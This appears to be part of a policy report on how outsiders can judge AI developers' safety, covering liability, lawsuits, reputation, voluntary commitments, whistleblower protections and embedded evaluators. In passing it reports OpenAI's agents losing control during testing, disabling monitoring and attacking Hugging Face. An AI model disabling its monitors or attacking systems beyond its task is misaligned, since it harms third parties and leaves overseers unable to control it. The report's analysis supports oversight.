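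A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another and guarantee some money for victims. But the nuclear fund is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about 21.5 trillion yen, then around $190 billion. The American law also limits what owners owe, so once damages reach that limit, owners pay no more for a worse accident. Financial liability therefore doesn't give owners enough reason to be careful, and safety also depends on inspectors who can shut down a reactor.

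### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Liability works like a bond that a developer posts involuntarily, with a court setting the amount after the harm. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

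OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

If Pusateri is right that every lab has this problem, lawsuits may do little to separate safe developers from unsafe ones. Suppose a safe developer's chance of paying is 8% instead of 1%, and an unsafe developer's is still 10%. A bond that separates them would then have to be between $50 billion and $62.5 billion, instead of between $50 billion and $500 billion. A court would have to set the penalty very precisely or judge how careful OpenAI had been, which requires much the same inside knowledge as an inspection.

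The state has had trouble getting that knowledge, despite its quarterly access to OpenAI's managers. It alleges that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It says these messages describe some incidents only in general terms. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. If the victim had been less competent, the attack might have gone untraced for much longer.

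The amount at stake is also uncertain. Testing an unreleased model brings in no revenue directly, so the profits from careless testing will be hard to calculate. Stelling and colleagues note that California law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework. Even if the state caught every violation, a developer would have to commit more than 5,000 for the fines to exceed a gain of $5 billion. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a separate suit over ChatGPT (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The total could be far larger if a court counted each affected user separately.

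For now, the court order may matter more than the money, because it could require better monitoring before the next incident. But the suit could also discourage developers from reporting incidents and making safety promises. California cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring. The state would have less to quote if a developer had published nothing, and would find it harder to prove deception if the developer had also made no promises. Courts can limit this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than disclosed incidents.

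### Reputation as a stake

A company that customers trust has something to lose even if it deposits no money. Klein and Leffler argued that even without courts, customers can keep a seller honest by paying more than the product costs to make, because a seller that cheats would lose the extra profit on future sales. Spending on things that would be worthless if the business failed, such as a brand, shows customers that the seller expects to stay in business for a long time.

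Suppose a developer earns an extra $2 billion a year because customers think it is careful. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, that reputation is worth $20 billion today. It could save $1 billion by skipping safety tests. If customers were sure to find out and leave, skipping the tests would cost far more than it saved. But if the chance of their finding out is only 4%, the expected loss is $800 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. Customers can increase the potential loss by paying more to a developer they trust, but reputation can't protect people from a breach that nobody ever discovers.

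Reputation can work quickly when customers find out what a developer has done. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sometimes gave users answers from a weaker model without telling them, to stop competitors from copying Fable's abilities. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers were dismayed, and that Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. The people affected were users with an obvious reason to complain, whereas someone endangered by a badly run internal test may never have heard of it and may not be a customer who can take their business elsewhere.

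### Whether developers keep their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was 53% overall, but only 17% for securing the numbers that make up a model.

A low score may mean that a company kept its promise without telling anyone. A high score isn't very reassuring, because a company can honor every commitment that outsiders know how to check and still run an unsafe test. OpenAI came first with 83%, and a year later its agents attacked Hugging Face.

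The safety policies that developers publish are promises too. Among the 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic's came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so the companies can't dismiss stronger promises as impractical. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers the companies' voluntary commitments the most weakly designed.

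A developer that commits itself to something in a policy can drop the commitment by revising the policy. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observes that the commitment existed when investors valued the company at $183 billion and was gone by the time they valued it at $380 billion. Heidy Khlaaf, of the research group AI Now, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

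Other developers had already made their caution depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't add meaningfully to the overall risk. In the February 2025 version of its policy, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Revisions have sometimes made the policies stronger, as when Google DeepMind broadened its policy in September 2025 to cover models that manipulate people.

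Both a safe and an unsafe developer might have made these revisions. A safe developer could conclude that stopping alone would only let someone worse take the lead, and changing a promise openly is better than secretly breaking it. But the revisions show outsiders that a developer can withdraw a promise with little penalty when it becomes hard to keep. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers state the largest risk they would accept, which would make it obvious when they lowered their standards. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating this limit.

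### When developers gave up money

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until other companies had comparable products. *Decoding Intentions* treats the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic kept losing possible customers while it waited. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a lead that Anthropic spent years trying to close. A developer that wanted only growth would probably have launched if it could, but Anthropic was small and may not have been ready to serve millions of users. Almost nobody outside the company could see at the time what it was giving up.

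The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was much more visible. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on a model it didn't intend to release generally. It gave selected partners access so they could use the model's hacking abilities to find and fix weaknesses in their own defenses. Anthropic lost sales by doing this, but an unsafe developer might have done the same. Restricting the model generated publicity and attracted large companies as partners, and a general release could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits after the first serious attack. Tech Trenches adds that about forty companies received the model and that it later leaked.

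Two months later, the US government restricted Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions at the end of June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Any losses Anthropic took from this pause are not evidence of its own caution, because it had no choice.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is better evidence. Anthropic insisted that its contract forbid using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon had said publicly that it didn't intend to do either, so the dispute was over whether that assurance would be legally binding (R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*). When Anthropic refused to back down, the Trump administration banned its products across the federal government and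 declared the company a "supply chain risk", which pressured other contractors to avoid it.

The contract was worth about $200 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's yearly revenue of about $14 billion (the blog post *The Thirty-Minute Proof*), so losing it wouldn't have been much of a sacrifice. The larger cost was the threat to Anthropic's other business, and several defense contractors had already begun moving to other AI providers (Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon is a test of U.S. credibility*). Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that people hailed the company and its chief executive as heroes.

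A developer interested only in money would probably have accepted the Pentagon's assurance, since it couldn't have known that the public would reward it for refusing. The case is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a lot for some of their principles. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because it concerned how a customer would use the product, and everyone could see whether Anthropic gave in. Anthropic wouldn't rely on the Pentagon's stated intentions without a contract, and outsiders have similar reasons to want more than Anthropic's stated intentions about safety.

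### Slowing down only with rivals

Anthropic now supports slowing AI development, but mostly on the condition that others do too. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company would carry out only one part of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposal on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic thinks the other parts would do no good unless the whole industry took part.

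A developer that cared about safety could reasonably refuse to slow down alone but offer to slow down together with its rivals. Suppose that slowing down alone for six months would cost it $20 billion and barely reduce the danger, because its rivals would carry on. If all of them slowed down, each might lose only $5 billion and the danger would fall considerably.

But a developer that didn't care about safety could make the same offer. If it expected at least one rival to refuse, it could look responsible without having to slow down. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's call to slow down came three days after its move to go public, but doesn't claim to know the company's motives. Investors also have a reason to doubt that Anthropic would slow down willingly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told them in its filing that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up the development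 of better AI.

Anthropic's argument that slowing down would let a less careful company take the lead is weakest when Anthropic is ahead. A developer with a three-month lead could spend that time on safety tests without falling behind anyone, though it would give up some profit.

OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if it comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify, so it has never had to give up anything.

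American competition law gives developers another reason to hesitate, because an agreement to pause could look like a conspiracy to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a case may deter companies even if they would win. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what it could lawfully agree with competitors. That request is consistent with wanting a joint slowdown, but an unsafe developer could make it as easily as a safe one.

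A developer could make its offer to slow down more believable by signing a contract that would take effect once named rivals had signed and the competition authorities had approved it. After signing, the developer would no longer control whether it had to slow down. Signing would be risky for an insincere developer, because its rivals might sign too.

Accepting outside evaluators, which Anthropic is prepared to do unilaterally, may be a better signal of safety than a pause, because a six-month pause costs safe and unsafe developers about the same amount of revenue. Evaluators who can see internal tests and publish their findings without the company's permission are a modest inconvenience to a developer with little to hide, but they could ruin an unsafe developer's reputation.

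## Can employees vouch for a developer's safety?

Unlike outside evaluators, a developer's engineers don't need an invitation to see how the company works. They know which tests it skipped and how worried their colleagues were before a launch. If they could safely disclose such things, outsiders might take their silence as a sign that there was little to report.

### What silence can tell an outsider

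Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious safety problem. If it is, 100 employees know, and each has a 2% chance of going public. The chance that at least one speaks up would then be 87%, so if nobody does, the outsiders should lower their estimate from 20% to about 3%. If only five employees know, the chance that one speaks up is less than 10%, and silence lowers the estimate only to 18%. A company can therefore make silence less informative by telling fewer people, without threatening anybody.

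Employees also have to notice a problem before they can report it, and better protection for whistleblowers can't help with problems that nobody notices. OpenAI's staff didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. If there is only an even chance that anyone at the company with 100 potential witnesses would notice a problem, silence from that company lowers the estimate to about 12%, not 3%.

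The calculation also treats each employee's decision as independent, but colleagues tend to have the same reasons to keep quiet. An engineer with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if her warning lowers the share price by 10%, and her colleagues lose money too. A confidentiality agreement may also stop her from showing anyone the evidence, and few people will believe her without it.

Hwang and Lund expect employees who are loyal to a mission to object when managers stray from it. But a loyal employee who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals may keep quiet to avoid helping them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

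Employees are more forthcoming when speaking up carries little risk. Most of the hospital nurses in the survey described earlier called their staffing unsafe. A nurse who answers a survey risks much less than one who calls a newspaper. An independent body could survey AI developers' staff in the same way, if the staff trusted it to keep their answers anonymous.

### When the law pays whistleblowers

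American law gives some employees a financial reason to speak up. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare workers have more opportunities to do this than most, because Medicare and Medicaid pay so many medical bills.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tested whether the difference matters. They used shareholder lawsuits, discarding weak ones, to identify 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the fraud. Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, and the table covers the rest.

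| | Healthcare | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged frauds | 17 | 135 |
| Exposed by employees | 7 (41%) | 19 (14%) |

A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. It remained when the researchers accounted for whether employees speak up more in regulated industries or in companies with fewer layers of management. The rewards didn't seem to attract baseless accusations, since the researchers discarded a smaller share of lawsuits in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471).

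Still, seven cases are very few. If employees had exposed only five, the healthcare figure would be 29%. The cases aren't entirely separate, since one executive, Donald McLendon, exposed both Columbia/HCA and Olsten. Money can't have been everyone's motive, because a HealthSouth vice president who came forward received a 27-month sentence and had to pay $6.9 million. The data also include only frauds that came to light, so they can't show how often employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

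Speaking up often hurt whistleblowers' careers. Among those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Whistleblowers had received three rewards, of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but only after years of waiting.

Job protection seems to have done less than money to encourage employees to report fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for whistleblowers at listed companies, but the share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. Only five cases came after the law, so it may have helped a little, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it did. They suggest that keeping one's current job does little to make up for being ostracized there.

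Rewards of this kind would be hard to copy for AI safety, because a careless test doesn't usually lose the government money that it could recover. Paying employees part of the fine wouldn't be enough. Even 30% of California's maximum fine of $1 million is $300,000, less than the engineer in the example would lose on her shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher who refused, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

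Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed it and released most former employees from their promises.

Because of the agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 was weak evidence of safety, and because the terms were secret, outsiders couldn't have known to discount it. Withdrawing the terms made later silence more informative, although current employees still have shares and careers to protect. The agreements don't show that OpenAI was hiding anything dangerous, since companies often ask departing staff not to criticize them.

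### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

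The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack, and he said on X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he worked on it. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior people knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

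Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, and somebody can break one in good faith, especially if the rule is new. The researchers want to defend their reputations, and OpenAI its decision. The letter doesn't accuse OpenAI of concealing a particular danger. OpenAI's leadership had already publicly expressed the main technical worry in the letter, that models are becoming harder to monitor.

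The dismissals may affect the remaining staff in the same way whoever is right. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say will probably say much less than the rules permit, and Korbak and colleagues fear that this is already happening. In the earlier example, if the dismissals halved each employee's chance of speaking up from 2% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 witnesses spoke up would fall from 87% to 63%.

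OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators. It could also let the Foundation's safety committee, one of the letter's recipients, review the evidence and publish its conclusion. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

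### A resignation from Anthropic

Coxon resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares.

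Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because someone who was sincerely mistaken would have given them up too. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies, so the warning seems unlikely to have been an attempt to make money.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. His statement about Anthropic's conduct is more reassuring than the same statement from the company would be, because he had just quit in protest and had little reason to protect it, though he could vouch only for what he had seen in four months.

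His larger warning was a forecast that colleagues with the same information could reasonably dispute, but at least one senior colleague agreed with it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Because a current employee could write this, other employees' silence about misconduct is somewhat more informative. Still, agreeing with a general warning is less risky than revealing that a particular test went badly.

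Outsiders should also expect some alarms to be false. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of a hidden problem, and that somebody at a large company would resign with a warning 90% of the time if there was a problem and 30% of the time if there wasn't. A resignation should then raise the estimate only to about 43%. A document that others can check should usually count for more than the resignation.

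### What the law protects

Three sets of laws offer AI employees some protection.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Most other staff; disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators |
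| The EU's whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Dangers that breach no rule; going public first, except in limited circumstances |
| US federal securities law | Employees of listed companies, and people who report to the securities regulator | Fraud and other breaches of securities law | Dangers that involve no deception of investors |

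California's law can cover conduct that is dangerous but legal if it poses a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A warning like Coxon's about the direction of the whole industry may not be specific enough. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it might not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR.

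The European rules protect more kinds of people, but only when they report a breach of the law. Careless testing could count as one, since the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. It is less clear how much the directive helps an engineer in San Francisco.

Federal law gives the narrowest protection to employees who report safety concerns. Now that Anthropic's shares are listed, an employee who reports that it lied to investors about its tests has a good claim to protection. If Anthropic had honestly told investors that its tests might miss a disaster, an employee who reported that the tests were reckless would have a much weaker claim. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would also protect employees who report serious dangers from AI, even if no law had been broken.

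### Evaluators who work inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see much of what its employees see, without owning its shares or hoping for a promotion. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings.

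After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and for embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

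METR has since reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The finding fed worries about the pace of development, but it only mildly tested METR's freedom to publish, since Anthropic had told investors that it was trying to speed up its research this way. A report that Anthropic had misjudged a risk just before a major launch would be a harder test.

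OpenAI has not gone as far. On September 12, Altman promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and in November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

Access alone doesn't make evaluators independent, because a company that can remove them has some influence over what they write. METR acknowledged this influence after its July investigation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little effect on decisions. For their work to count as outside verification, evaluators would need to be able to choose which records to examine and whom to interview. They would also need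 a fixed term that the company couldn't cut short over an unwelcome finding, and the right to publish without its approval. The company could still ask them to withhold details that would help an attacker, but someone outside the company should settle disputes about which details qualify.

Embedded evaluators could also make it safer for employees to raise concerns. An engineer who would never call a newspaper might tell an evaluator which test to look at, and the evaluator could check the records without naming her. After Korbak's dismissal, she would want a written rule allowing her to talk to evaluators.

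The evaluators could then publish a short statement every three months on whether they had seen everything they asked for and whether the company had stopped anyone from talking to them. If a statement did not appear, outsiders would know to ask why.
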